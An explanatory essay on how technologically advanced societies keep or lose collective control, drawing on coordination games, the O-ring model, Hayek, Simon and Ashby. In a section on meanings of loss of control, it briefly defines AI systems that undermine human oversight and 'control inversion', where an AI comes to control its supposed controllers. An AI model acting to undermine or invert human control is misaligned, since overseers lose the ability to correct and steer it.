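# Collective Control and Coordination in Technologically Advanced Societies

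## What is collective control, and how can a society lose it?

Collective control is the ability of a group of people to set attainable goals together, revise them as circumstances change, and achieve them reliably. The group can be a household, a firm, a city or a country. Keeping this ability is harder in societies that divide their work among many specialised domains, such as energy, food, finance, science, government and the media, each with its own people, knowledge and rules. Nobody understands more than a few domains well, yet each domain depends on the others. For example, a hospital needs power, the power company needs credit, and the bank needs courts that will enforce its contracts. Some writers fear that such societies are becoming less able to govern the whole, partly because of their own technologies, while others think that nobody ever governed the whole.

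Control means different things in different professions. Military writers use the word for a commander's authority over subordinates, management theorists for the process by which managers get people to carry out a strategy, and engineers for adjusting an input to get a desired output. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition meant to be broad enough to cover a power plant, a school teacher and a political party. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve those goals reliably. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen whatever anyone does, and the winner of a fair lottery did not control the result, because luck is not a reliable way to achieve a goal.

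A group can have control in this sense even if no one person is in charge. Chin and colleagues give the example of the mathematicians who published together under the name Nicolas Bourbaki from the mid-1930s. They all wanted to restate modern mathematics in a rigorous, abstract form, and they met regularly and criticised every draft together.

Control also depends on the goal. Chin and colleagues use a function f(g, s), where g is a goal and s is a system, meaning the people, equipment and procedures that pursue the goal. The function returns "yes" when the goal is plausible and the system can reliably reach it. A group has control of a goal g if it has a system available for which f(g, s) = yes. The group is in control generally if it only ever picks pairs of goals and systems that return "yes".

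The general version lets a group stay "in control" by lowering its goals, because Chin and colleagues leave it to whoever sets the goal to judge what counts as plausible and reliable. For example, a city that gives up on drinkable tap water and aims only to warn residents to boil it would still count as in control. A claim that some society has lost control is much easier to test against a specific, fixed goal.

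### Four conditions, and how each can fail

Chin and colleagues argue that control depends on four conditions: setting and resetting goals, a working control loop, enough variety of response, and enough alignment among the goals of the people involved. A city council, for example, might want safe water at every tap through a dry summer.

The council has to agree on that goal and keep adjusting the smaller goals beneath it. Public health is the ideal, a secure supply for the coming decades is a strategic goal, cutting leaks this year is a tactical one, and opening a certain valve tonight is an operational one. A deadlocked council may fail to agree on any rationing plan but still run the buses well, in which case it has lost control in only one area. Or it may promise unlimited water at low prices and drain both the reservoir and the budget, which reduces what it can plausibly aim for next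 year. Refusing to change a small goal can also wreck a large one. Chin and colleagues describe a tourist who loses his whole holiday because he won't change his planned route to the airport when the road closes. Goals can also drift. Researchers who set out to publish good work may end up trying to publish as much as possible, and a water department may come to focus on tidy compliance reports instead of safe water.

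Once the council has a goal, its staff need a control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing the situation, deciding what to do, and acting. Sensing goes wrong when readings arrive late or leave people out. Chin and colleagues imagine a bus company that cuts routes using data from its timetable app and so overlooks elderly passengers who don't use the app. A city that estimates demand from smart meters would likewise overlook houses without them. Decisions can stall when there are many options and little time. They can also make the problem worse. If officials announce a shortage, households may fill their bathtubs, which raises demand and leads the officials to issue a sterner announcement. Even a sound decision fails if the tanker trucks arrive a week late or in the wrong district.

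A loop can run exactly as planned and still fail because the people running it have too few possible responses. Under the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's principle of requisite variety, which Chin and colleagues adopt, a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it must counter. Repair crews who can handle one burst water main may be unable to handle three hundred after a hard frost. A council that meets monthly is too slow for contamination that spreads in hours. Chin and colleagues also separate what a system could do (its intrinsic variety) from what it will do in practice (its effective variety). Only effective variety counts, so backup wells don't help in August if a budget rule forbids anyone to switch them on.

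The remaining condition concerns the goals of the many people and offices inside the city, which need not be identical. Chin and colleagues call two goals aligned if pursuing one helps to achieve the other, misaligned if pursuing one jeopardises the other, and irrelevant to each other if neither effect occurs. Goals can be misaligned between levels, as when the city pays a contractor per repair logged and the contractor logs repairs that never happened. They can also be misaligned between equals, as when the planning office approves new suburbs that need a lot of water while the water department urges residents to use less, even though each office is doing its job. Short-term goals can conflict with long-term ones, as when the city pumps its wells dry to solve this summer's problem at the expense of the next ten summers.

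The last two conditions are in tension. A rule that forces every engineer to ask permission before closing a valve keeps engineers in line with policy, but it also removes responses that the night shift may badly need. Chin and colleagues treat this trade-off as a normal part of running any large organisation, one that managers have to keep rebalancing. Because of it, more central command doesn't automatically give a society more control.

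The conditions also overlap. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 after a rubber seal failed on a cold morning. One can blame the seal, which could not cope with the cold (too little variety), or the drive to launch often, which conflicted with launching safely (misalignment). Chin and colleagues see these as complementary views of the same event. That seems right, but it makes their framework more useful as a checklist of what to inspect than as a way to prove a single cause.

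### Losing a tool, losing an outcome, losing to someone else

Writers often mean different things by "loss of control." One meaning is losing control over a particular technology. Most of the literature on artificial intelligence uses the phrase this way, to describe a system whose actions human overseers can no longer constrain. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) collects the competing definitions, including active versions, where the AI system undermines human control, and passive ones, where people stop exercising meaningful oversight.

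Losing control over a machine is different from losing control over the outcomes people care about. If the software that runs a city's water pumps starts ignoring commands but crews can still work the valves by hand, the city has lost a tool but still has running water. If the software obeys every command but the reservoir is empty, the engineers control their machines but not the water supply. Chin and colleagues put outcomes first, and they point out that disruption alone can make people lose control of an outcome, without any machine gaining it.

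Control can also pass from one group to another. Chin and colleagues describe a delivery driver who steals the truck and everything in it. He is in control because he sets a goal and achieves it, while the company has lost control of its deliveries. In the city's case, a private operator might run the water system very well but take over every decision about prices and pipes, leaving none to the residents. Whether that counts as a loss depends on whether one cares only about water or also about having a say. The most extreme case of this question is what the AI literature calls control inversion, where the AI system comes to control its supposed controllers.

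All of these losses come in degrees, and they differ from person to person. Chin and colleagues use the Titanic as an example. If only four compartments had flooded, the crew would have lost those compartments but probably still reached New York. Five flooded, and they lost the ship. Some passengers lost everything, while others lost their luggage and their schedule but still achieved the goals they valued most, staying alive and getting to America. Whether control has been lost therefore depends on whose control is meant, and over what. Not every loss is a disaster. A skidding driver may recover and arrive on time, and a city with a spare pumping station can cope with a breakdown in the main one. Losses are dangerous when a low-level failure spreads upward or destroys the means of recovering from it.

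### Coordination and coordination failure

Managers inside the water department can settle most disagreements by giving orders, but often nobody can give orders across domains. The water plant runs on electricity, for example, but the power company has its own managers, and neither organization reports to the other. They need coordination, which means adjusting separate activities to one another to produce a joint result. A coordination failure is a joint result that is worse than one people could have reached by adjusting their activities in this way.

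Sometimes people only need to coordinate their actions. For example, a power company might plan to shut down a line for maintenance on the same day that a water plant plans to refill its tanks. Neither cares much which day it gets, as long as the days differ, so a phone call solves the problem. Chin and colleagues give the example of an assistant who salts the food and a chef who doesn't know and salts it again. Both wanted a good meal, but they lacked information that an announcement or a fixed habit would have supplied.

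In other cases, interests conflict and information isn't enough. Suppose two towns draw on the same underground water. If both hold back, each gets a benefit of 3. If both pump heavily, each gets 1. If only one pumps heavily, it gets 4 and its neighbour gets 0. Each town does better by pumping heavily whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). So both pump heavily and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The towns may understand it completely and still both pump heavily. To avoid this, they need something that changes the payoffs or makes promises believable, such as meters and fines, or a long relationship in which each town can punish the other for cheating.

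Many real problems mix the two. Neighbouring cities may both want a common standard so they can connect their pipes, but each would prefer the other to pay for the conversion. The distinction still matters because a technology that helps people share information will help most with matching, and may do little for towns that already know how their actions affect each other.

### The objection that nobody was ever in control

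If coordination is this difficult between two towns, humanity may seem never to have had any control to lose. The engineer Edward Lee argues in *Are We Losing Control?* (2021) that "we never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." He finds it absurd that 7.8 billion people could collectively control anything. He also rejects what he calls "digital creationism", the belief that technology results from deliberate top-down design. In his view, technology evolves as engineers produce variations, mostly by recombining older tools, and users and their culture determine which ones survive. He borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote that the sea shaped Breton fishing boats because fishermen copied the ones that came back.

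Others reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. Murphy (2022), in *The Ride of Our Lives*, compares humanity to children on an amusement ride with a steering wheel that does nothing. He argues that societies that adopted fire, farming or fossil fuels outcompeted those that declined them, so adoption was never a real choice. Hanson, in *No One Rules The World*, stresses how hard coordination is. He argues that people act locally for local ends, that the combined result is something most of them dislike, and that new technology has mostly appeared whenever someone somewhere wanted it enough. In *Humanity Can't Steer Its Future Much*, he extends this doubt to steering in general.

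Part of this is correct. Under the definition from Chin and colleagues, nobody controlled the spread of farming if competition made it inevitable. They also concede that humanity as a whole has no central authority, explicit objectives or designed control loop. The claim that humankind once controlled its own history and recently lost that control is not believable.

But the objection is weaker than it seems. *The Choice Transition*, an essay on the forces that shape history, argues that people have trouble steering the long-run future because they understand little of it, care mostly about nearer things, and struggle to coordinate. All three obstacles are matters of degree. People steer quite well at small and medium scale, as when they put up buildings or run mass vaccination campaigns, and they have occasionally managed something larger, such as the abolition of slavery or the treaty that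 protected the ozone layer. The essay acknowledges that large projects have had important consequences nobody expected, and that the number and skill of their supporters don't explain well which ones succeeded. Markets, arms races and the spread of ideas also still push events in directions no one chose.

Lee himself ends by saying that people can nudge the process, and that gentle nudging can turn even a supertanker. But the process can respond well or badly to nudges, and people can get better or worse at giving them. Lee (2024), in *Are We In Control?*, later asks to what extent humans control the development of technology, which allows for gains and losses. A city can become worse at supplying water, and a parliament worse at passing budgets, even if neither was ever all-powerful. The objection does rule out treating "humanity" as the loser by default. Anyone who claims a loss has to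 say which group could once do what, and show that it no longer can.

### The argument under examination

With these terms in place, the worry about technologically advanced societies can take the form of an argument with three premises.

1. Advanced societies depend on coordination among specialised domains for the things their members most need.
2. When that coordination fails, the cost can be very high and at worst catastrophic, because damage in one domain can spread to others and can destroy the means of recovery.
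3. Technology can weaken the collective decision-making that coordination needs, either by damaging it directly or by making a society harder to steer faster than its members learn to steer it.

Therefore, an advanced society can lose control over the outcomes its members care about most, at catastrophic cost, without anyone having chosen that result.

The third premise is the most open to dispute. Domains also adjust to one another through prices, habits and technical standards that nobody votes on, so weaker collective decisions do harm only where these fall short. Technology can also make coordination easier, as when the managers of the power company and the water plant settled their scheduling conflict by telephone.

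## Why does a complex society depend on coordination across domains?

Advanced societies depend on coordination because their members specialise. A family that grows its own grain and draws its own water can ignore its neighbours for weeks, but a dialysis nurse relies on strangers for her food, power, water and wages. In return, she does one job that they couldn't do for themselves.

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim gave the classic account of this dependence in *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893). He argued that shared beliefs hold people together in small societies where everyone does much the same work, while people in large societies are held together by their differences, because each needs what the others make. He thought specialisation arose because more people in closer contact compete harder for the same living, and specialising eases that competition. A shoemaker and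 a hatter, for example, can work in the same street without putting each other out of business.

Durkheim thought people could depend on one another and still fail to coordinate. He called a division of labour without adequate rules "anomic", and his examples included commercial crises and conflict between workers and employers. A producer in a small local market could see roughly how much people wanted. Once his market covered a whole country, he could no longer see this, so he made too much or too little. Durkheim expected rules to grow out of regular contact between trades, and he blamed the crises of his time on industry changing faster than the rules could. His argument about dependence does not rely on his broader history, which rests on weak evidence. He judged what held a society together by whether its laws punished offenders or made them compensate their victims, and later anthropologists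 found plenty of compensation in small societies too.

Specialists also come to think differently from one another, which makes their work harder to coordinate. Lawrence and Lorsch (1967), in *Organization and environment*, studied ten American companies (six in plastics, two in packaged food and two in containers). They compared each company's research, production and sales departments on how far ahead people planned, what goals they cared about, how they dealt with colleagues and how formal their work was. Within a company, the departments that differed most tended to have the most trouble working together.

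The plastics firms faced fast-changing science and markets, and they needed very different departments. A chemist might wait years for a result, while a plant manager wanted to ship that day's batch. The most successful plastics firms had very different departments that still worked well together, but this took extra staff whose only job was to coordinate them. The two container makers had a steadier business and more similar departments, and the more successful one could settle most things through the ordinary chain of command. Research of this kind led to what management scholars call contingency theory, which the podcast Talking About Organizations summarises as the view that no single way of structuring an organisation is best.

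The evidence comes from only ten firms, and two of the industries supply only one comparison each. Successful firms may also have hired more go-betweens because they could afford them. Still, coordination is likely to be harder for a whole society than for a firm. A plastics company can hire someone to coordinate its chemists and its sales staff, but nobody has that job for a country's power companies and hospitals unless a government or an industry body creates it.

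### When one bad part spoils the whole

The cost of a poor fit depends on how the parts combine. If contributions simply add up, one worthless contribution among a hundred loses about 1% of the total. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, studied the case where contributions multiply. He named his model after the rubber seals that failed on the shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. Expected output in the model is

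y = k^a × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

Here n is the number of tasks, and each q is the average share of the product's full value that remains after a worker has done one task. B is output per worker (with one unit of capital) when every task is done perfectly, and k^a is the contribution of capital. A q of 0.95 can describe a worker who always leaves the product with 95% of its value, or one who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and ruins the product the other 5%. Kremer assumes that workers' mistakes are independent of each other and that a firm can't make up for low quality with more workers, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one.

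Suppose a product needs 100 tasks, each of which independently goes right with probability 0.99. The chance that all of them go right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Raising the probability for each task to 0.999 increases that chance to about 90%, but if the product then grows to 1,000 tasks, it falls back to 37%. A producer who keeps adding tasks therefore has to make each one more reliable to maintain the same overall success rate.

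Splitting a job among more people doesn't by itself add tasks in this sense. Kremer points out that one can describe a waiter as doing a single task with a q of 0.97, or as doing three tasks (taking the order, serving the food, collecting the bill) with a q of about 0.99 each, which multiply to the same 0.97. The odds fall when the split adds a new thing that can go wrong. A handover between specialists often does, because a perfect operation is worth little if the power company has scheduled maintenance for the same hour.

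Kremer also shows that a firm should keep adding tasks until the proportional gain in value from one more, B′(n)/B(n), falls to −log q, the proportional loss from one more chance of a mistake. That loss is about 1% when q is 0.99 and about 0.1% when q is 0.999. Firms with more reliable workers therefore choose more complicated products. If the same holds for societies, people who can rely on each other will build more complex things, which work only if everyone stays reliable.

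A weak task also lowers the quality of work in other tasks. Kremer imagines an economy in which the quality (q) of every worker in two tasks, machine maintenance and accounting, drops by half. Output falls by 75%, because 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The reward for skill in all the other tasks also falls by 75%, so workers in those tasks have less reason to train, and quality drops further. A shortage of good accountants would ordinarily raise their pay and draw people in, but Kremer notes that the market may not fix a bottleneck in public goods such as policing, electricity, water or transport.

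Firms sometimes respond to unreliable suppliers by supplying themselves. In Russia, McDonald's couldn't buy good enough beef and wasn't allowed to import it, so it arranged its own beef production. Chinese factories provided schools and housing for their workers. Kremer observes that such firms avoid unreliable suppliers but become vulnerable to breakdowns in their own, longer production chains. Trade is often a better solution, since a country that can't make good ball bearings can import them, though it can't import a police force as easily.

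Kremer supports the model by listing facts it would explain, such as the huge income gaps between countries and the higher pay of secretaries at top law firms. He grants that each fact may have other causes. The model therefore shows how small lapses could have large effects, but not how much of an economy works this way.

### Coordination can fail even when everyone wants the same thing

People often have to commit before they know what others will do. Suppose a city's hospital, power company, water plant and telephone company would all gain from a joint plan for a major flood. The plan works only as well as its least prepared member allows, and preparing costs money. All four would like everyone to prepare thoroughly, but if the hospital expects the telephone company to skimp, it would be wasting money by preparing thoroughly itself.

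*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports experiments on a game with this structure. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the design. In groups of 14 to 16, each student chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. Each then received $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest effort in the group, minus $0.10 times their own effort. The experimenters announced the lowest effort and the group played again. The table shows some of the payoffs.

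| Own effort | Lowest effort in group is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

Everyone does best when everyone chooses 7, and nobody gains by choosing less, because a player who drops to 6 while the rest stay at 7 gets $1.20 instead of $1.30. This makes the game different from the prisoner's dilemma of the two towns sharing groundwater. The large groups still failed to coordinate on 7. Their choices varied widely at first and then fell. From the fourth round on, at least one player in every large group chose 1, the lowest effort, and within ten rounds 72% of the players had done the same.

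The players had understood their incentives. When the experimenters made effort free, 84% chose 7 immediately and 96% did so by the fifth round. Then the experimenters brought back the cost, and despite their recent success together, 84% of the same people had dropped to 1 within five rounds. Yet when the experimenters split the groups into fixed pairs and kept the cost, 90% of players reached 7 within seven rounds.

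Group size matters because a high choice is worthwhile only if every other player makes it too. Suppose players choose only between 7 and 1. Choosing 1 pays a certain $0.70. Choosing 7 pays $1.30 if everyone else also chooses 7 and $0.10 otherwise, so it is the better choice only if the chance that everyone else chooses 7 is above one half. With one partner, a player needs to be just over 50% confident in that partner. With 15 others choosing independently, the probabilities multiply, as in the O-ring model, and the player needs to be more than 95% confident in each of them (0.955¹⁵ is about one half). Crawford attributes the failures to this "strategic uncertainty", or doubt about what other players will do. In a companion experiment, payoffs depended on the median effort instead of the minimum, so one player's low effort had little effect. Those groups stayed near their starting median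 and did not fall to the lowest effort.

Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, investigated how some large organisations come to work well. In the earlier results he collected, 86% of pairs had a minimum of 7 by the fifth round, compared with 18% of groups of three and none of the 24 groups with six or more members. Real organisations rarely start large, so Weber began with pairs and added players slowly, usually one at a time, until each group had twelve. In nine sessions the newcomers had seen the group's earlier results, and everyone knew that they had. In three other sessions the newcomers knew nothing about those results.

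In all five comparison groups that started with twelve players, the minimum fell to 1. Among the nine groups whose newcomers knew the history, five held a minimum of at least 3 for two or more rounds at full size, and three of those reached 7. The three groups with uninformed newcomers had all dropped to 1 by the time they had eight members. The samples are small, and four of the nine informed groups also ended up at 1. When Weber counted each group as a single observation, the differences were only suggestive (one-tailed p-values just below 0.1 and 0.07). He also let four people act as managers and choose how fast their groups grew. All four grew their groups too fast, but two then started again more slowly and succeeded.

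Weber offers no remedy for a large group that is already stuck in a bad habit, which is the position of most countries that have one. Communication seems to help less than one might hope, since he cites experiments in which large groups could communicate and still struggled. Changing the payoffs works better. So does letting players choose whom they deal with, because careful players can then exclude careless ones until they improve. That choice is not always available, since a hospital can replace its laundry service but usually not its power grid.

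Skill and goodwill alone don't solve the problem. *Google as God?* (2013), an essay on the risks of the information age, cites crowd disasters and traffic jams that form for no visible reason, both of which can happen even when everyone involved is well trained and trying hard to prevent them.

### Prices, orders and shared rules

Much of the coordination between domains happens through prices, without anyone planning it. Hayek (1945) explained in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that this matters because running an economy well takes both scientific knowledge and knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle or which lorry is coming home half empty. Practically everyone has some knowledge of this kind that others lack. A planner who collects it as statistics has to ignore differences in location and quality that may determine the right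 decision, and the figures may be out of date when they arrive. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot must decide.

But people on the spot know little about the rest of the economy, and prices give them a summary of it. In Hayek's example, someone finds a valuable new use for tin, or a source of tin disappears. The price rises, and users of tin economise without needing to know why it has become scarce. Some of them switch to other materials, whose prices then rise, so people who don't use tin adjust too.

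Coordination through prices is the best reason to doubt that a complex society needs much collective decision-making, but it works only where someone owns a resource and can sell it. Two towns that share an aquifer overpump it because neither has to pay for the water the other loses. Prices also need time to work. A shortage of electricians will raise their pay and bring in apprentices over several years, but a hospital can't bid for electricity during a blackout.

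People often use authority to coordinate what prices don't. A government, for example, can order power companies to reconnect hospitals first. Authority can also be delegated. In *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, notes for an MIT computer science course, Saltzer (1996) uses the example of naming computers on the internet. Every computer needs a different name, and a single office couldn't have handed out 450 million of them. Instead, the people at the top created "edu" and put someone else in charge of it. That person created "mit" and delegated it in the same way, down to a man in one building who could name a machine "ginger" without checking with anybody. Central command of anything larger is far harder, for reasons well beyond the number of names.

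Shared rules coordinate people without a price or an order each time. Crawford illustrates this with two traffic situations. When two cars meet head-on on a narrow road, "keep left" works as well as "keep right", provided everyone follows the same rule. At a crossroads, one driver must go while the other stops, and no habit that treats all drivers alike can achieve this reliably. If half of drivers tend to go and half tend to stop, two drivers who meet get it right only half the time. A traffic light gives them different roles, so they can get it right every time.

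Professional training also coordinates work. *Structure in 5's*, a synthesis of research on how organisations divide and coordinate work, describes organisations that rely on standardised skills and leave many decisions to highly trained staff. An anaesthetist and a surgeon who have never met can operate together because each knows what the other's training covers. This arrangement suits complex but stable work, and is weaker when a problem is new or falls between two professions.

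### Building so that less coordination is needed

A society can also organize its work so that its parts need to adjust to one another less. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) illustrates this with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who both make excellent watches of about 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by customers' phone calls. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, combines ten of these into a larger unit, and assembles a watch from ten larger units. When the phone rings, he loses only the small unit he is working on.

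Suppose each watchmaker has a 1% chance of interruption each time he adds a part. Hora finishes a ten-part unit without interruption with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Tempus finishes a whole 1,000-part watch without interruption with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 44 in a million. Simon calculated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch, but he made a mistake, which Saltzer corrects in his course notes.

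The right method is to count the expected number of steps. If p is the chance of an interruption, adding the last part of a unit takes 1/(1 − p) tries on average, and the watchmaker has to rebuild all the earlier parts before each try. Working this through for a unit of k parts gives

steps = [1/(1 − p)^k − 1] / p

With k = 1,000, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps. Hora needs about 10.6 steps for each ten-part unit and has 111 units to make (100 small, 10 larger and the watch itself), so he needs about 1,174 steps. This makes him about 1,973 times faster. Simon's conclusion still holds, although his estimate was off by a factor of two.

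The result depends heavily on how often the phone rings. If the chance of an interruption is only 1 in 10,000 per part, the same formula gives Tempus about 1,052 steps and Hora about 1,111. Tempus is now slightly faster, because Hora has extra joins to make. During a long period with few interruptions, a firm that builds like Hora will look wasteful next to one that builds like Tempus.

Simon called a structure like Hora's nearly decomposable, meaning that its parts interact strongly within their own unit and weakly with other units. He pictured a building with good insulation between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles inside each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room even out within hours, but differences between rooms take days to even out. Each room therefore behaves almost independently over a short period. Over a long period it depends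 on the other rooms only in an aggregate way, so an observer needs only one thermometer per room.

This matters for coordination because people inside a unit can adjust to one another constantly while paying only occasional attention to everyone else. Simon thought the economy had this structure, since the price of most goods depends strongly on only a few other goods and on broad averages. He made an exception for consumption, which has strong links to almost everything because consumers buy from nearly every industry. Electricity, payments and telecommunications now look like exceptions too, because each connects strongly to nearly every other domain and its disruptions can spread widely.

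The economist Nicolai Foss complains in *Simon on Hierarchy* (2006) that Simon tended to favor hierarchy over markets. The watchmaker parable doesn't support that preference, because Simon used "hierarchy" broadly, for any system whose parts contain smaller parts, with or without a boss. A market of independent firms, each with its own departments, is a hierarchy in this sense. Saltzer worries that designers may struggle to find the right units among thousands of plausible wrong ones, and that units suited to current conditions may be hard to adapt when conditions change. For example, a government with separate ministries for water and housing can avoid many meetings between them, but the two must coordinate when the country needs to build homes in a dry region.

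### Which domains can absorb failure

Taken literally, the O-ring formula overstates the damage a single failure does. Thousands of things go wrong in a large city every day, yet nearly everyone still gets food, mainly because there are substitutes, stocks and backups.

When parts have substitutes, the whole can succeed even if some of them fail. In the earlier example of 100 tasks, each with a 0.99 probability of going right, the chance of overall success rises from 37% to about 98% if people can work around up to three failures. If a city loses several restaurants or a bus route, its people will eat elsewhere or walk.

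Backups do even better if they fail independently. If each of the 100 tasks has a spare that also works 99% of the time, the original and the spare both fail only once in 10,000 tries, and the whole succeeds about 99% of the time. But suppose a tenth of failures have a cause that also knocks out the spare, such as a flood that reaches both generators in the same basement. The chance of success then falls to about 90%. Chin and colleagues think humanity's resilience has historically rested on having many parts whose failures were uncorrelated. If every hospital in a country runs the same software, the number of hospitals is a poor measure of how well the country could cope with a software fault.

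Stocks let one domain keep working for a while when another fails. A mill with a month's grain can keep running through a two-week rail strike, but not a two-month one. Stocks also reduce the need for exact timing between domains, since the farmer and the miller no longer have to agree on a delivery day. But holding stocks costs money, and owners are tempted to run them down after several good years, when working without protection against interruptions, as Tempus did, seems profitable.

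Some domains have much more of this protection than others. Clothing has nearly all of it, because there are many makers and most people own enough clothes to delay buying more. Food has many producers and keeps well as grain, though fresh food and the shops that sell it depend on steady deliveries. Electricity has much less protection, because grid operators have to match supply to demand from moment to moment and can store only a small part of what a country uses. A town's tanks may hold a day or so of treated water, and few towns have a second network of pipes. Payment systems can fall back on cash only if people still carry it and shops still accept it. Emergency care can't wait at all. A country also can't simply import most of these services when its own supply fails, and Kremer expected bottlenecks to persist in such cases.

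Bodies that make binding decisions are a special case, because societies deliberately have only one of each. A second supreme court wouldn't serve as a backup to the first, since whoever lost in one would appeal to the other. Nor would a second central bank issuing the same currency, or a second parliament passing rival budgets. Such bodies can still build up something like a stock by making decisions in advance. In some countries, last year's budget carries over automatically if parliament can't agree on a new one, so schools and hospitals stay open during the deadlock. But a rule like this covers only the situations the people who wrote it foresaw.

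## Can anyone steer a society too complex for one mind to grasp?

The people in charge of a large system can run out of responses, just as a budget rule written in advance can. W. Ross Ashby's principle of requisite variety describes how much a controller can achieve with a limited number of responses.

He described regulation as a game. An opponent picks a disturbance, the controller sees it and picks a response, and a fixed table gives the outcome. The controller wants the same good outcome every time. Ashby assumed that giving the same response to two different disturbances always leads to two different outcomes, so each disturbance needs its own answer. Suppose there are 16 disturbances and the controller has only 4 responses. The first four rows of the table could look like this:

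| Disturbance | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **a** | b | c | d |
| 2 | d | **a** | b | c |
| 3 | c | d | **a** | b |
| 4 | b | c | d | **a** |

Disturbances 5 to 8 follow the same pattern with outcomes e to h, 9 to 12 with i to l, and 13 to 16 with m to p. The controller can get outcome a for the first four disturbances by using each response once, but cannot get it for the fifth. No other table would help, because an outcome can appear only once in each column. With four columns, one outcome can cover at most 4 of the 16 disturbances, so at least 16/4 = 4 different outcomes remain, however skilful the controller is. Reducing them to one outcome would take 16 responses.

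Ashby usually measured variety with logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Sixteen disturbances have a variety of 4 bits and four responses have a variety of 2 bits, so the outcomes have a variety of at least 2 bits, or four outcomes.

In practice, the requirement is often weaker. If a single response can produce the same outcome for up to k different disturbances, the minimum falls by a further log k. With k = 4, the controller's four responses could be enough. Ashby compared a tortoise, whose shell makes many kinds of blow harmless, with a fencer who wears no armour and has to parry each thrust. Stocks and spare parts work like the shell. A city with a full reservoir, for example, doesn't need a separate plan for every kind of dry spell.

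Having enough responses is necessary for control but not sufficient, since the controller may still choose badly. Choosing well takes information, and Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), put a limit on what each bit of it can achieve:

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

ΔH is the reduction in uncertainty about the state of a system. "Open" means the controller acts without looking, "closed" means it looks first, and I(X;C) is the information it gains by looking. Suppose a valve is equally likely to be open or shut, and a worker can only flip it or leave it alone. Flipping it blindly leaves the odds at 50:50. If she looks first, she gains one bit of information and can remove one bit of uncertainty by flipping the valve only when it is open. For each bit a controller gains, it can remove at most one bit more than it could by acting blindly. A longer paper,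 *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, leaves for future work both systems with many interacting parts and controllers that learn, so the formula is only an analogy for a government.

Ashby applied his own law to politics and calculated that Hitler, who was often said to have total control over Germany, had "just 1 man-power" as a regulator. He added that the future would have to test this claim. It sounds odd because a dictator can do more than a private citizen. The law counts an order to one sentry and an order that moves a million soldiers as one response each, so it does not measure how large their effects are.

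### How complexity depends on scale

In *Complexity Rising* (2002), the physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam also considers size, using what he calls a complexity profile. Scale here roughly means how many people have to act together for a behaviour to count. The profile plots the number of independent behaviours at each scale or larger.

A crowd in a station has a very high count at the smallest scale, because everyone is going somewhere different, but a count close to zero at large scales, because the movements cancel out. A Roman legion on the march has a low count at the smallest scale, because every soldier does the same simple thing, but together they produce one behaviour on a very large scale. A company lies between the two, with many specialised teams doing different things that fit together.

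*A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2022) illustrates the trade-off with a leader, two deputies, and two subordinates under each deputy. Each of the seven makes three decisions. In one version, everyone copies the leader, and in another the lower levels have some freedom. The freer version could work in many ways. In the one used for the table, all seven people share one decision, each deputy's team of three shares another (the leader makes her own), and each person makes the third alone.

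| Arrangement | Scale 1 | Scales 2–3 | Scales 4–7 | Total over all seven scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone copies the leader | 3 | 3 | 3 | 21 |
| Some decisions shared, some free | 11 | 3 | 1 | 21 |
| Everyone decides alone | 21 | 0 | 0 | 21 |

The total is always 21, because seven people make three decisions each. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam call this the sum rule. It means that people who act together on a large scale give up some freedom to act differently on a small one. But the rule assumes a fixed set of people with fixed abilities. Bar-Yam points out that population growth and fossil fuels let industrial societies become more complex at every scale, since one person with an excavator can do the work of many people with shovels.

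### The bottleneck at the top

In a strict hierarchy, two workers who need to coordinate must go through a boss they share. Bar-Yam argues that this boss becomes a bottleneck because all the information they need about each other has to pass through him. If the health and transport ministries can coordinate only through the president, their coordination is limited by how much information he can take in and pass on. Millions of people may carry out his decision, so the hierarchy increases the scale of what he can do, but it can't make their joint behaviour more complex than he can handle.

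With more managers, each one can supervise fewer people, filter the information going up and fill in the details of orders coming down, so the workers can have much more varied jobs. But coordination between the largest branches still goes through the person at the top. Bar-Yam expects direct contact between the branches to replace the hierarchy once that coordination is too complex for one person.

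Bar-Yam's best example is a big city's food supply, which can include thousands of supermarkets, tens of thousands of restaurants, and many suppliers and kinds of transport. Nobody coordinates all of it. A central planner would have to reduce it to a few products in a few shops, which he says happened under communism. Hayek reached a similar conclusion by arguing that planners can't gather local knowledge.

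The argument has some gaps. Almost no organisation is a strict hierarchy, and Bar-Yam notes that people in real organisations talk directly to colleagues in other branches. He never shows where the limit lies. He estimates that one person can communicate at most a lifetime of video to another, or about a million CD-ROMs, but he gives no comparable figure for the links between a country's ministries. His historical examples have other explanations too. Companies may have cut middle managers because computers took over their paperwork, and planned economies also gave people poor incentives.

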